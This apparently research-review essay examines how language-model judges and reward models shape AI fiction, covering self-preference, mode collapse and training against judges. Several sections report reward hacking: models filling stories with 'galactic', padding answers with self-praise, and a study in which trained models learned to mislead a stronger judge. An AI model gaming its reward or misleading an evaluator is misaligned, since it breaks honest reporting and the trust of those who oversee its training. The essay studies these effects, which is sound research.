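Another option is a panel of judges. When Pombal and colleagues replaced GPT-5's verdicts on code with the majority vote of five judges from different families, the ratio for GPT-5's own failures fell from 20 to 4.2. On simple instructions, the improvements were too small to distinguish from noise. Voting cannot remove errors that most of the judges share. The five judges agreed more than chance would predict even on criteria that every answer had failed, where any agreement beyond chance must come from shared mistakes. The panel benefited more from accurate judges than from judges of different families.

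The obvious remedy for a story benchmark is to use a judge unrelated to any of the writing models. The results for related models show that excluding only the judge's own stories isn't enough. But an unrelated judge may be hard to find, because companies don't fully disclose their training data and many models have been trained on other models' output. Pombal and colleagues call the definition of relatedness an open question.

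Even an unrelated judge may overrate AI writing in general. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes a judge that scored critiques of arguments. Before training, it gave 29% of the worthless critiques written by models a score of at least 0.9 out of 1, compared with 10% of equally worthless critiques written by people. The models' fluent, confident style might explain the difference. But the comparison is a little unfair because judge models helped select the AI critiques for the dataset, which favored critiques that judges tend to overrate.

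Training the judge reduced the problem. On one test set, the untrained judge scored nearly a third of the worthless AI critiques at 0.9 or higher, while the trained judge scored none that high. A judge of fiction could receive similar training, but it would need examples of AI stories that sound good but that readers dislike. Those readers would have to agree on which stories these are.

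## What happens when a model is trained to please a judge?

A judge's bias moves some models up or down a benchmark ranking, but when the judge is used in training, its bias changes what the model writes from then on. At each step, the model writes a group of stories, the judge scores them, and training makes the stories that scored above the group's average more likely. The adjusted model then writes the next group. As this repeats, the model writes more of what the judge scored highly and less of everything else.

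Many training methods add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which helps to keep the text fluent. Write π₀(y) for the probability that the starting model produces story y, π(y) for the probability under the trained model and r(y) for the judge's score. Training then tries to maximize

average of r(y) − β × average of log(π(y) / π₀(y)),

where both averages run over the trained model's own stories and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible model under this objective is

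π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β).

To see why, let Z be the sum of the right-hand side over all stories. The objective equals β log Z minus β times the average of log(π(y) / π*(y)). That average is never negative and is zero only when π and π* are identical.

Suppose a model writes safe stories 60% of the time, the judge scores them 0.5 higher than the others, and β = 0.25. The odds of a safe story start at 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. Training multiplies them by exp(0.5 / 0.25) = exp(2) ≈ 7.4, which gives odds of about 11, or 92% safe stories. If the developer starts a second round from the new model, the odds grow by the same factor, to about 82, or 99% safe stories.

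The example assumes that training reaches the optimum, which real runs with a limited number of steps may not. It also assumes that every safe story scores exactly 0.5 above every other story and that the judge never changes. The second round changes the share only because the penalty now measures distance from the new model. If it still measured distance from the original, the share would stay at 92% however long training continued.

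A smaller preference leads to the same result after enough rounds. With a gap of 0.05 instead of 0.5, the model goes from 60% to only 65% after one round, but it reaches 92% after ten rounds and 99% after twenty.

This can happen even when the judge is accurate. A judge that perfectly matched the average reader might also rate safe stories 0.5 higher, because the average reader likes them slightly more, and the trained model would still write almost nothing else. A theoretical paper, *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026), reaches a similar conclusion for several training methods, including GRPO. They all reduce diversity when the objective is a single number, though in different ways.

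### Why the score goes up

A score can rise because the stories are improving, because the writing model has learned to exploit a flaw in the scoring, or because it has converged on a style that the judge consistently scores higher. For the story narrated by a piano, the model might learn to write a better ending, to add a note explaining how moving the ending is, or to end every story with the piano alone in an empty room.

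The training score rises in all of these outcomes, so it can't be used to tell them apart. Readers who compare stories without knowing their source can detect the useless note. But they may like the empty room, and would have to read many stories by the same model to notice that they all end there. A model can therefore converge on one style even as each of its stories improves.

### "Galactic"

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, ran this kind of training long enough to see it go wrong. They started with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model that had already been post-trained, and trained it on 12,414 of the Reddit prompts in Fein and colleagues' LitBench, using one of the LitBench reward models to supply the reward. At each of 200 steps, the model wrote 16 stories for each of 32 prompts, 102,400 stories in total.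 They also tested intermediate versions of the model on EQ-Bench's creative-writing test, with GLM 5.2 scoring the writing from 0 to 100.

The reward model's score rose throughout training, but the EQ-Bench score peaked at 58.9 and fell to 54.8 by the last step. By then, almost every story the model wrote for a separate set of 971 prompts contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt was about. The share of stories preceded by reasoning that mentioned r/WritingPrompts also rose from 1% to 59%, even though the reward model scored only the stories.

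In a second run, Baldo and colleagues added a method they call Dynalize. Every five steps, GLM 5.2 receives 32 recent stories with their reward scores and looks for bad habits in the high-scoring ones. It can add one penalty at a time, and only if the habit appears in stories for at least two different prompts. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, then checks every new story against the current list, and the reward becomes

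reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalties that apply.

A penalty leaves the list when none of the sampled stories trigger it any more.

| Training | Best EQ-Bench score | Final EQ-Bench score | Reward model's score, late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 58.9 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| With evolving penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

The reward model scored the first run's stories 1.26 points higher than the second run's. Taken at face value, that gap means readers would choose the first run's stories about 78% of the time under the Bradley-Terry formula. On the benchmark, however, the second run scored 5.7 points higher. Much of that difference comes from letting the first run continue past its peak of 58.9. Had it stopped there, it would have been 1.6 points behind the second run's final model and 3.2 points behind its best version.

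The reward model learned from human votes, so the experiment shows what happens when training heavily optimizes a writing model against an imperfect model of Reddit's taste, not what an untrained judge prefers. The benchmark is also scored by a language model, GLM 5.2, which wrote the penalties too. The second run may have scored better partly because the penalties taught the writing model to avoid what GLM 5.2 marks down. In a parallel experiment on counseling conversations, two other judges confirmed the advantage, but the fiction results have no such check and no human ratings. The spread of "galactic" is more solid evidence because it can be checked by counting the word.

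The 15 penalties give a good idea of what the reward model had encouraged. Some describe plain failures, such as stray Chinese characters in the middle of English sentences, or a character whose name changes partway through. No group of readers is likely to want those. Others describe recognizable storytelling habits:

- The stakes grow until they are cosmic. In one story, a sheep is a "world anchor" that prevents the destruction of a continent.
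- A villain or skeptic hears a short speech and changes sides in the same scene.
- A guilty hero learns that the harmful act secretly saved many lives.
- The protagonist founds a movement that transforms society over several decades.

Readers on a forum for short fantastic stories may well enjoy each of these in moderation. The word "galactic" could therefore reflect a flaw in the reward model or a mild preference among Reddit voters that training amplified, much as in the example of the safe stories. The experiment can't show which explanation is right. Fein and colleagues' test with crowd workers also suggests that the reward model was a weak guide to AI-written stories from the start.

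Baldo and colleagues tried to fix a counseling model's bad habits by improving the reward model. One habit was opening replies with "Okay", which the counseling model came to do in about 60% of replies. They made about 15,000 new training pairs in which the rejected reply showed one of the known bad habits, and retrained the reward model on these and the original 30,000 or so. Its accuracy on test pairs hardly changed (78.6% against 78.5%). When they used it to train a new counseling model, the benchmark score again rose and then fell, and most of the bad habits were new ones. Accuracy on a fixed set of pairs is evidently a poor predictor of how reliable a reward model will be once another model is trained to maximize its scores.

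### Length and self-praise

The same problem appears in Chinese writing tasks. In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of Qwen3-32B-Base, a model that had only been pretrained. One version used an ordinary reward model. The other, called Writing-Zero, used a generative reward model that writes principles and a critique before it scores two texts side by side.

The first version's responses had an average length of 1,872, of which 417 (22%) was unnecessary explanation or praise of the response itself. Writing-Zero's responses had an average length of 1,292, of which 58 (4%) was such padding. Such padding is a clear example of exploiting a flaw, because a reader who asked for a story gains nothing from a paragraph about how well the story meets the request.

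The first version also began to produce gibberish during training, and much of its output became unreadable. Yet on WritingBench, a public benchmark that uses a language-model judge, it scored 8.87 out of 10, the highest of any model in the study. Writing-Zero scored 8.29. Jia and colleagues also had their own test, scored by a reward model they had fitted to human preferences on that test. Writing-Zero scored higher on this test, with 3.84 against 2.83 for the first version.

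Surprisingly, the ordinary reward model agreed with human preferences more often than the generative one on fixed pairs of cultural and creative texts (64.7% versus 57.5%). But the two versions also used different training algorithms and amounts of preference data, so the comparison doesn't show that written critiques caused the difference.

One weakness of Writing-Zero's algorithm is that it ignores how strongly the judge prefers one story to another. It picks one story from each group at random as a reference, and every other story gets +1 if it beats the reference and −1 if it doesn't. Suppose the judge always ranks a safe story above any other kind, even if only slightly, and that stories of the same kind beat each other half the time. For the earlier model that writes safe stories 60% of the time, a safe story averages 0.4, because it always beats the 40% of references that are not safe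 and its results against the rest average zero. Any other story averages −0.6. The gap is 1.0 whether the judge's scores differ by 0.5 or by 0.05. With β = 0.25, a single round would take the model from 60% to 99% safe stories.

### Who measured the gains?

Several studies report that training on a judge or reward model produces better writing. If another language model measured the improvement, the result may show only that the two models favor the same things or miss the same flaws. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that when models were trained without a penalty for diverging from the starting model, the training judge's scores could rise while a stronger judge's scores fell. Some models even learned to mislead the stronger judge.

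Human readers are a better check, and four studies used them. *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models* (Wei, Lu and colleagues, 2025) had the smallest task, training a 7-billion-parameter model to write Chinese greetings for festivals and other occasions.

| Study | Source of the reward | Human check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *POLARIS* | Gemini 3 Flash with a long rubric | Two annotators, 60 pairs | 67.5% against the starting model, 51.2% against a model three times as large |
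| Li and colleagues | A judge trained on screenwriters' choices and on other models' shared verdicts | Annotators, 300 prompts | 72.4% wins and 17.5% losses against the model before reinforcement learning |
| Wei and colleagues | A judge that marks each greeting good or bad | Human experts | Excellent festival greetings rose from 57.6% to 95.0% |
| Jia and colleagues | The generative reward model, applied to a model already trained on examples | Human raters, 166 prompts | 47 wins, 106 ties and 13 losses against the starting model |

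People preferred the trained model to its starting point in all four studies, so training on a judge can produce real improvement. The best evidence probably comes from Li and colleagues, whose model also beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, winning 59.1% of comparisons and losing 25.4%. The quality of the reward mattered too. Their judge agreed with screenwriters on 68.3% of pairs, compared with 54.1% for an ordinary reward model. When the rest of the training was the same, human annotators preferred stories from the model trained on the better judge 62.7% of the time.

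The other results need qualification. Training Wei and colleagues' model to imitate examples had already raised its share of excellent festival greetings to 90.0%, so reinforcement learning added much less than the table suggests. A greeting is also far shorter than a story and leaves less room for differences in taste. Jia and colleagues compared their model with one trained from the same starting point on the ordinary reward model, and human raters gave theirs 28 wins, 120 ties and 18 losses. If the two models were equally likely to win, a split at least that uneven among the 46 decided cases would occur nearly one time in five.

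*POLARIS* allows a rough comparison between human readers and Gemini 3 Flash, the judge that supplied the reward. On one set of prompts, Gemini 3 Flash's choices gave the trained model an Elo rating of 1419, against 1086 for the starting model and 1285 for the larger one. On the usual Elo scale, these ratings imply that the trained model would beat the starting model about 87% of the time and the larger one about 68% of the time. Its win rates with human raters were 67.5% and 51.2%. The human study used different prompts, and its two raters agreed only moderately, which pulls win rates toward 50%. Still, the improvement seems to have been larger by the training judge's ratings than by people's.

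Self-preference is an unlikely explanation, because Gemini 3 Flash ranked its own stories below the trained model's. A preference for visible literary features seems more likely. An early rubric rewarded qualities such as voice, scene and emotional depth, and models trained with it produced what *POLARIS* calls "systematically purple prose", so the researchers added the penalty for overwrought language. Earlier comparisons could only suggest that judges prefer such features, but here the preference changed what a model wrote.

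The penalty didn't fully solve the problem. The human annotators liked the trained model's distinctive voice but repeatedly complained of heavy language, too much jargon and contradictory details. In one story, a former hacker on a first date describes the evening in terms of firewalls and packet loss. An automatic grader gave it 18 out of 20 for voice and 7 out of 20 for avoiding overwrought prose. One annotator thought the jargon worked but the story's logic didn't. The other learned a good deal about the narrator's inner life and "nothing much of the date".

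A judge may be most useful early in training. A weak writing model makes many mistakes that almost any reader or judge would mark down, such as losing track of the plot or stopping halfway. Once those are gone, differences in score depend more on the judge's particular taste and on flaws in the scoring. The gains in *POLARIS* and in the study by Wei and colleagues, which both started from small models, are consistent with this, as is the late decline in Baldo and colleagues' benchmark scores. The results of Li and colleagues fit less well, because reinforcement learning still clearly improved a large model that had already trained on a great deal of fiction. If the idea is right, human evaluations of small models are a poor guide to what happens when a leading model trains on a judge. A proper test would follow one writing model through a long training run and have human readers evaluate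 its writing at every stage, which none of these studies did.

### Judging one story at a time

People who carefully compare stories in pairs can still miss that a model is converging on a single style, because the reader of each pair may reasonably prefer a "galactic" story to a dull one.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compared stories in pairs and measured the variety of the whole set with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct kinds of text a set contains. On story prompts from r/WritingPrompts, the model scored 6.9 after pretraining. Two versions that had been through full post-training scored about 2.6, a loss of 63%, but a language-model judge preferred their stories to the original model's more than 97% of the time. A third version went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, with no reward for creative writing. It kept almost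 all of its diversity but won only about half of its comparisons.

This shows that a model can win nearly every comparison while the range of meanings in its writing shrinks. It doesn't show that a judge's reward caused the narrowing, since full post-training also includes imitating examples and preference training. The variety of words stayed the same or increased as the variety of meanings fell, so counting distinct phrases would have missed the change.

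One remedy is to make a story's reward depend on the other stories in its group. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) uses a trained classifier to sort a model's answers into clusters with the same meaning. It then combines each answer's quality score with a measure of how much it differs from the rest, so the largest rewards go to answers that are both good and unusual. The trained models kept their original diversity and improved on creative-writing benchmarks. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) applies the idea to fiction. It first gives a model more pretraining on creative writing, then rewards groups of stories that vary in genre, style, tone and the names of people and places, as long as each story meets a basic standard of quality.

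With such rewards, a safe story receives a smaller reward when safe stories already make up most of its group, so the judge's 0.5-point preference no longer pushes their share to 99%, as it did in the earlier calculation. Somebody still has to decide which differences count, because a model could satisfy a measure based on names and genres by telling the same story about a baker, an astronaut and a knight.

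### When the writing model is also the judge

Some laboratories let the model judge its own writing. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes using this approach to train Kimi K2 on creative writing and other tasks without a checkable answer. The model writes several responses to a prompt, then acts as a critic and ranks them by comparing pairs against three sets of rubrics. One describes the general values the assistant should have, another is meant to stop the model from exploiting flaws in the scoring, and human annotators wrote the third for particular kinds of request. The critic can also weigh most of these rules against its own "internal priors", so its existing taste still affects the rankings.

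According to a summary by the cloud company DigitalOcean, the report's rules include bans on opening praise and self-justification. Jia and colleagues had measured much the same behavior in their own model.

The critic first learns to judge from public and in-house preference data. During reinforcement learning, the developers keep updating it with results from tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics and code. They argue that this also grounds its more subjective judgments. It may well make the critic more careful, but those results contain no information about whether readers like a metaphor.

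K2's training also resembles the two-round example. Its penalty measures distance from the previous version of the model, not from a fixed starting point, so small changes can accumulate. Other parts of the training counter bad habits. A limit on length discourages padding, and early in training the developers sample responses in a way that makes unlikely words more common, so the model tries a wider range of ideas.

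Ordinary self-preference is less of a problem here than it might seem. If a critic adds two points to everything it wrote itself, and it wrote every candidate, the bonus cancels out. The danger comes from a critic that prefers whichever of its own stories is most typical of it. Suppose the bonus for each story is γ × log π₀(y), which is higher for text that the model finds more predictable, and the critic has no other preference. Putting this into the formula for the best model gives

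π*(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + γ/β).

With γ = β, training squares every probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the model's safe stories and its other stories are treated as just two possible outputs, with probabilities of 60% and 40%, one round raises the share of safe stories to 69%. If the new model becomes the critic for each following round, the share rises to 84% and then 96%. The critic gives higher scores to the outputs it is already more likely to write, whether or not they are safe, and each round makes those outputs more likely. A model that started with 60% ornate stories would end up writing almost nothing else.

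Studies disagree about whether judges favor predictable text, so it is uncertain whether real critics have such a bonus. The calculation also leaves out the rubrics and the updates from checkable tasks, either of which could outweigh the bonus.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) documents how the effect of a small stylistic reward can spread through several generations of models, though in ordinary chat and not in fiction. It traces the models' growing habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to the training for ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality. A reward meant to encourage playful language gave higher scores to answers with these words in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked. The personality accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins.

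The habit spread beyond that personality. As the words became more common in its answers during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without it. OpenAI also found many examples of the words in the text it used to train GPT-5.5 by imitation. It describes a loop in which a model picks up a rewarded habit, its answers become training data, and the next model shows the habit even more readily. The company removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training. In its coding tool, OpenAI had to instruct the model not to bring up goblins.

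## How much of the sameness in AI fiction comes from judges?

A reward model can make a writing model repeat itself, as it did when almost every story contained the word "galactic". But ordinary assistants also learn from example answers and human preferences, and either could narrow their writing without any judge. To estimate the judges' share of the sameness, we need to know how much there is and where in training it appears.

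### How similar are the answers?

For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues gave more than 70 models the same 100 open-ended requests, ranging from metaphors to product descriptions, and collected 50 answers per request from each model. They converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared answers by cosine similarity, which is close to 1 for texts that mean nearly the same thing and close to 0 for unrelated texts.

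In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were almost as close, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models produced the same motto, word for word, for a social media page about wealth and self-help.

For scale, randomly paired answers from the whole collection have a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that this comparison makes 0.8 look more remarkable than it is, because two answers to the same request share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary even if their ideas have nothing in common. A fairer comparison is between answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief.

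Schaeffer and colleagues made this comparison with the original answers of 43 models. When a language model sorted the answers by idea, pairs with different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70, and 20% of them exceeded 0.8. When a clustering algorithm sorted them, the median was 0.72 and 32% exceeded 0.8. Jiang and colleagues had reported that 61% of pairs exceeded 0.8 under a sampling method intended to increase variety. This rate is 1.9 to 3.1 times the rate for pairs with different ideas, so some of the effect remains, but it is much smaller than it appeared in the original comparison.

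Neither paper measured how similar people's answers would be. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with crowd workers but dropped it because they suspected most submissions were AI-written. The missing human baseline matters because people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so a hundred people asked for a metaphor about time might well write about rivers too.

In the best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind*, the answers to a request for a metaphor about time seemed to form two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what each answer compared time to. In the original data, 90% of the answers mentioned a river and only 3% mentioned weaving. The description of two clusters was wrong, but the answers still had little variety. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics Schaeffer and colleagues tested.

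Jiang and colleagues have since softened the paper's claims. The current version describes "two visually prominent regions" in a two-dimensional plot and says that random pairs are not a matched baseline. It no longer concludes that the remedy must come from training, and instead calls training "another crucial component" alongside changes in how people sample from models. The similarity figures are the same, and there is still no human baseline. The paper lists pretraining data, alignment, memorization, contamination and generalization as possible causes.

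### The lighthouse keeper

Stories provide clearer evidence, because there is plenty of human fiction to compare them with. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2026) examines 20,000 stories that four small models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI wrote in response to five minimal prompts, such as "Write a story" and "Tell me a story". At least one of 11 words appeared in 88.3% of the stories. Claude Haiku 4.5 titled 56% of its stories "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

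The table shows five of the 11 words. The last three columns give occurrences per million words.

| Word | Share of AI stories | AI stories | Published novels | Stories in OLMo 3's post-training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lighthouse | 51.2% | 3,005 | 5.5 | 10.1 |
| keeper | 48.1% | 1,495 | 7.2 | 10.0 |
| Elias | 26.5% | 2,428 | 2.7 | 52.7 |
| Mara | 16.7% | 5,200 | 3.9 | 21.7 |
| Elara | 13.1% | 1,221 | 0.0 | 108 |

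"Elias" is about 900 times as common in the AI stories as in the novels. The comparison is imperfect because nobody asked the novelists to "write a story" with no further guidance, and people given that prompt might also fall back on stock characters. But it's very unlikely that half of them would choose a lighthouse. Hamilton and Mimno report similar behavior with more complex prompts and larger models.

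They then searched the training data of OLMo 3, the only one of the four models whose data is public. Stories with one of the 11 words made up 3.0% of the stories in the imitation data, 8.0% in the preference-training data and 10.9% in the reinforcement-learning data. The rising share seems to implicate the later stages, but the imitation data contained more of these stories, 2,092 against 548 and 370 in the other two sets.

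Hamilton and Mimno found 3,053 documents that could have taught OLMo 3 the pattern, but they did not retrain the model without them. They also stress that the words are far too rare in the data for frequency alone to explain the result. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) therefore goes a little too far when it credits them with tracing the pattern to its source documents. Hamilton and Mimno guess that training teaches models to avoid copyrighted characters and adult content, which are common in the post-training stories. This would favor inoffensive, uncopyrighted characters such as a lighthouse keeper called Elias.

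Hamilton and Mimno counted only the preferred answers in the preference data, so their count can't show whether judges favored the name Elias. If the rejected stories mention Elias much less often, whoever chose between the stories helped spread the name, but if they mention it just as often, the choices did not favor it.

### People also prefer familiar text

A judge need not have made that choice. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that human labelers cause much of the narrowing through typicality bias, a preference for text that resembles what is already familiar. They cite psychological research showing that people tend to like what they have seen before and to think better of text that is easy to process. They model a labeler's reward for text y as

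r(y) = r_true(y) + α × log π₀(y),

where r_true is the text's real merit, π₀(y) is its probability under the starting model and α is the strength of the bias. The best possible model under the usual training objective is then

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(y) / β).

This has the same form as the result for a model that judges its own writing and prefers its most predictable stories, except that here the preference comes from people. If several stories are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them, and training makes the most likely story even more likely. Better reward models would not help, because a perfect model of these labelers would reproduce their bias. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) adds that collecting more labels would not remove the bias either.

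Zhang and colleagues estimated α from 6,874 pairs of assistant answers that human raters had scored as equally correct. The more predictable answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating, and α was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on the model used to measure predictability. An answer one standard deviation more predictable than its rival was 17 to 19 percentage points more likely to win than an answer one standard deviation less predictable than its rival.

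These estimates use the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole text, so they cannot go straight into the exponent. To see the effect, suppose two equally good stories have the same length and one has 18% lower perplexity, a difference of 0.2 in average log-probability. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.25, training multiplies its odds against the other story by exp(0.57 × 0.2 / 0.25) ≈ 1.6. If the model originally wrote the more predictable story 60% of the time, it would do so 70% of the time after training.

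I am less sure that this applies to fiction, for two reasons. The raters were scoring the helpfulness of assistant answers, where plain, conventional wording is often a virtue. Also, two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or organization, so some of the apparent bias may be a reasonable preference for better writing.

*Verbalized Sampling* also roughly compares human and AI labels. Five pretrained models computed the probability of both answers in 2,500 pairs from each of several preference datasets. The preferred answer was the more probable one in about 59% of pairs on average in both HelpSteer2, where people supplied the ratings, and UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 did. This is weak evidence, because the datasets contain different answers and the pairs were not matched for quality, but it suggests that replacing people with a judge neither creates the bias nor makes it much worse.

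### Where in training variety disappears

If preference labels were the main cause of sameness, variety should fall mostly during preference training. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) followed one model, OLMo 32B, through pretraining, imitation, preference training and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. At each stage, the model continued the openings of human-written stories, and the researchers compared its continuations with the real ones. The stories came from *The New Yorker*, writing workshops and a website where anyone can publish.

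The table shows the results for the *New Yorker* stories. The first measure is how unevenly a story moves from topic to topic (the standard deviation of the distance in meaning between neighboring sentences, divided by the mean distance). A low value means the story moves in steps of similar size. The second measure is variation in style across stories, scaled so that human writing is 1. The third is variation in style among five continuations of the same opening, scaled so that the pretrained model is 1.

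| Stage | Unevenness of topic shifts | Style variation across stories | Style variation for one opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 0.105 | 1.00 | – |
| Pretraining | 0.096 | 6.03 | 1.00 |
| Imitation | 0.089 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Preference training | 0.081 | 0.49 | about 0.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.081 | 0.52 | about 0.4 |

On the second measure, imitation cut variation from about six times the human level (6.03) to 16% below it (0.84), which is nearly all of the total loss. But some of the variation it removed was probably just erratic writing. Preference training then took the model from 16% to 51% below the human level, and it also caused most of the loss of variation among continuations of the same opening.

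The imitation step is also harder to interpret, because the prompt changed along with the model. The pretrained model received only the opening of the story, while the later versions all received an instruction in the same chat format. The comparison between imitation and preference training is therefore cleaner.

The range of emotion narrowed too. About 20% of sentences in the human continuations expressed conflict and 29% were neutral, compared with 7.5% and 45% in the model's continuations by the end of training. The final model also continued all three sets of stories in nearly the same style, even though the human-written *New Yorker* stories differed clearly from the other two sets, which resembled each other. Li, Zhu and colleagues did not test whether readers notice any of this, and they don't identify the cause. They suggest that preference labelers may reward conventional continuations,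 and that businesslike example answers may also influence the model's fiction.

Other models lose variety at other stages. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* followed two versions of a smaller OLMo 3 model and averaged the results over 15 tasks, only one of which was story writing. The Think version lost 62% of its original diversity during imitation and another 4% during preference training, while the Instruct version lost 38% and 23%. Think had imitated text by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, while Instruct had learned from a wider range of sources. The researchers attribute the difference mainly to the data, although Instruct also started from the already narrowed Think model, which complicates the comparison.

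*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* cites work by Liu, which found that imitation preserved diversity and preference training reduced it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* points out that collapse isn't inevitable, and that some models are more varied than the text they are meant to match. No single training stage causes the sameness in every model.

Training a model to imitate examples can narrow its writing without anyone comparing two stories. If the examples come from two other models, the new model learns those models' habits, including any that an earlier judge encouraged. Preference training does require comparisons, and a language-model judge may make them. The Instruct version's preference data included pairs that a GPT model had judged. Neither OLMo study reports how much of the loss of variety came from such pairs. The reinforcement learning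 in both used checkable tasks, so neither shows what happens when a judge of fiction supplies the reward.

### Does training give judges a taste for predictable stories?

*Is the Judge Its Twin?* tests whether post-training that makes a model's writing more predictable also teaches the model to reward predictable writing when it acts as a judge. If so, a writing model would get no credit from that judge for becoming more original.

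The study used OLMo-2 and Zephyr, two families of 7-billion-parameter models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Each of the seven copies wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts, including one about the last phone call ever made. The researchers used the other family's pretrained model to measure the average surprise per token, which is the logarithm of perplexity.

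After imitation training, OLMo-2's stories were 9.2% less surprising to an outside model than those of its pretrained version. Zephyr's were 24.9% less surprising, a fall in perplexity from about 8.2 to 4.9. After preference training, the reductions from the pretrained versions were slightly smaller, at 7.0% and 24.0%. Zephyr's preference labels came from GPT-4, so in this case training on a judge's choices did not make the stories more predictable to the outside model.

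Preference training did make the stories more typical of their own family. Relative to its pretrained version, OLMo-2's final model predicted stories from its family's preference-trained model better than stories from the imitation-trained one, even though the preference-trained model's stories were slightly less predictable to Zephyr's pretrained model. The same happened with Zephyr, but there the final model was scoring its own stories, and models generally predict their own writing well.

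Each copy then judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family. A pretrained model can't reliably follow an instruction to write a verdict, so the researchers showed it both stories and the start of a sentence, "The more creative response is Response", and read off the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the next token. They did the same with "better" in place of "creative", averaged over both orders of the stories and fitted

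P(choose x) = a + b × (surprise of x − surprise of y) + c × (log length of x − log length of y).

A negative b means that the judge prefers the more predictable story when the lengths are equal.

These numbers mean little if the judge can't tell better writing from worse, so the researchers also gave every copy 60 pairs, each with a story and the same story with its words in random order. A copy passed if it chose the intact story at least 80% of the time.

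| Judge | Slope b, asked for "better" | Chose intact story, asked for "better" | Chose intact story, asked for "more creative" |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, pretraining | −0.057 | 100% | 95% |
| OLMo-2, imitation | −0.048 | 97% | 47% |
| OLMo-2, preference training | −0.064 | 98% | 47% |
| OLMo-2, final | −0.069 | 98% | 48% |
| Zephyr, pretraining | +0.024 | 97% | 88% |
| Zephyr, imitation | +0.023 | 88% | 13% |
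| Zephyr, preference training (final) | +0.076 | 98% | 40% |

When asked which story was better, every judge passed, and training hardly changed the slopes. OLMo-2's moved from −0.057 to −0.069. Surprise scores in an average pair differed by 0.40, so this change made the final judge about half a percentage point more likely than the pretrained one to choose the more predictable story. Zephyr's slope moved in the opposite direction. Every judge's estimated preference for predictable stories grew by less than one percentage point, if it grew at all. At 95% confidence, the upper bound on the increase was 2.7 points for an average pair and about 5 for the pairs that differed most.

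The judges did worse when asked which story was more "creative". Every trained judge failed the test, and Zephyr's imitation-trained version chose the scrambled text 87% of the time. It put 99% of its probability on the two permitted letters, so it was evidently following the answer format. Using the model's usual chat format made no real difference. The result resembles Heilig's finding that much larger OpenAI models gave high marks to literary nonsense, although he asked about literary quality rather than creativity.

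Training also made the judges more sensitive to story order when they were asked about creativity, and more likely to choose the longer story. None of the judges reliably detected when a story answered the wrong prompt.

### How far that result goes

The main weakness of the experiment is that the two stories in each pair always came from different stages of training. Models from later stages write more predictably, so it is hard to tell a judge that favors predictable stories from one that favors stories by better-trained models. When the researchers controlled for the stage, some of OLMo-2's slopes changed sign. They therefore report only that they did not detect the expected change, and draw no conclusion about which way the judges lean.

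They tried to solve this by getting Zephyr to write pairs of stories that differed in predictability but not in quality. Asking for a response with a probability below 10% produced melodrama that was no less predictable. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely words more common, did lower predictability but also produced a story that contradicted itself. Choosing the least predictable of Zephyr's ordinary stories had a similar problem. The two researchers read eight pairs without knowing which story was which and preferred the more predictable story in six, so a judge with the same preference would be agreeing with them.

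The models are small and old by the standards of 2026, and the intervals are based on only ten prompts. The stories stopped after 220 tokens, some mid-sentence. A leading model that writes out its reasoning before judging may behave differently.

The study also measures how a judge's preference changes during training, not how strong it is at the start. OLMo-2's pretrained version was the only judge with a statistically clear preference for predictable stories when asked which was better. A judge could acquire such a preference in pretraining and keep it, so the result can be consistent with Wataoka and colleagues' finding that four of six finished models favored low-perplexity answers more than people did.

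Even a small shift could matter if the judge supplies a reward. Suppose training moved a judge by 5 points, so that it chose the more predictable of two equally good stories 55% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the score gap would be ln(0.55/0.45) ≈ 0.20. With β = 0.25, one round of training on those scores would raise a writing model's share of predictable stories from 60% to 77%. A one-point shift would raise it to 64%.

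### What judges could still explain

Judges may do more to make different companies' models resemble one another. If two companies train their writing models on the same judge, both models shift toward the stories it scores highly, even if they started out very different. A leaderboard can have a milder effect even if no one trains on its scores. If several companies each pick the version of their model that ranks highest on EQ-Bench, they are all selecting for writing that the same Claude model scores highly.

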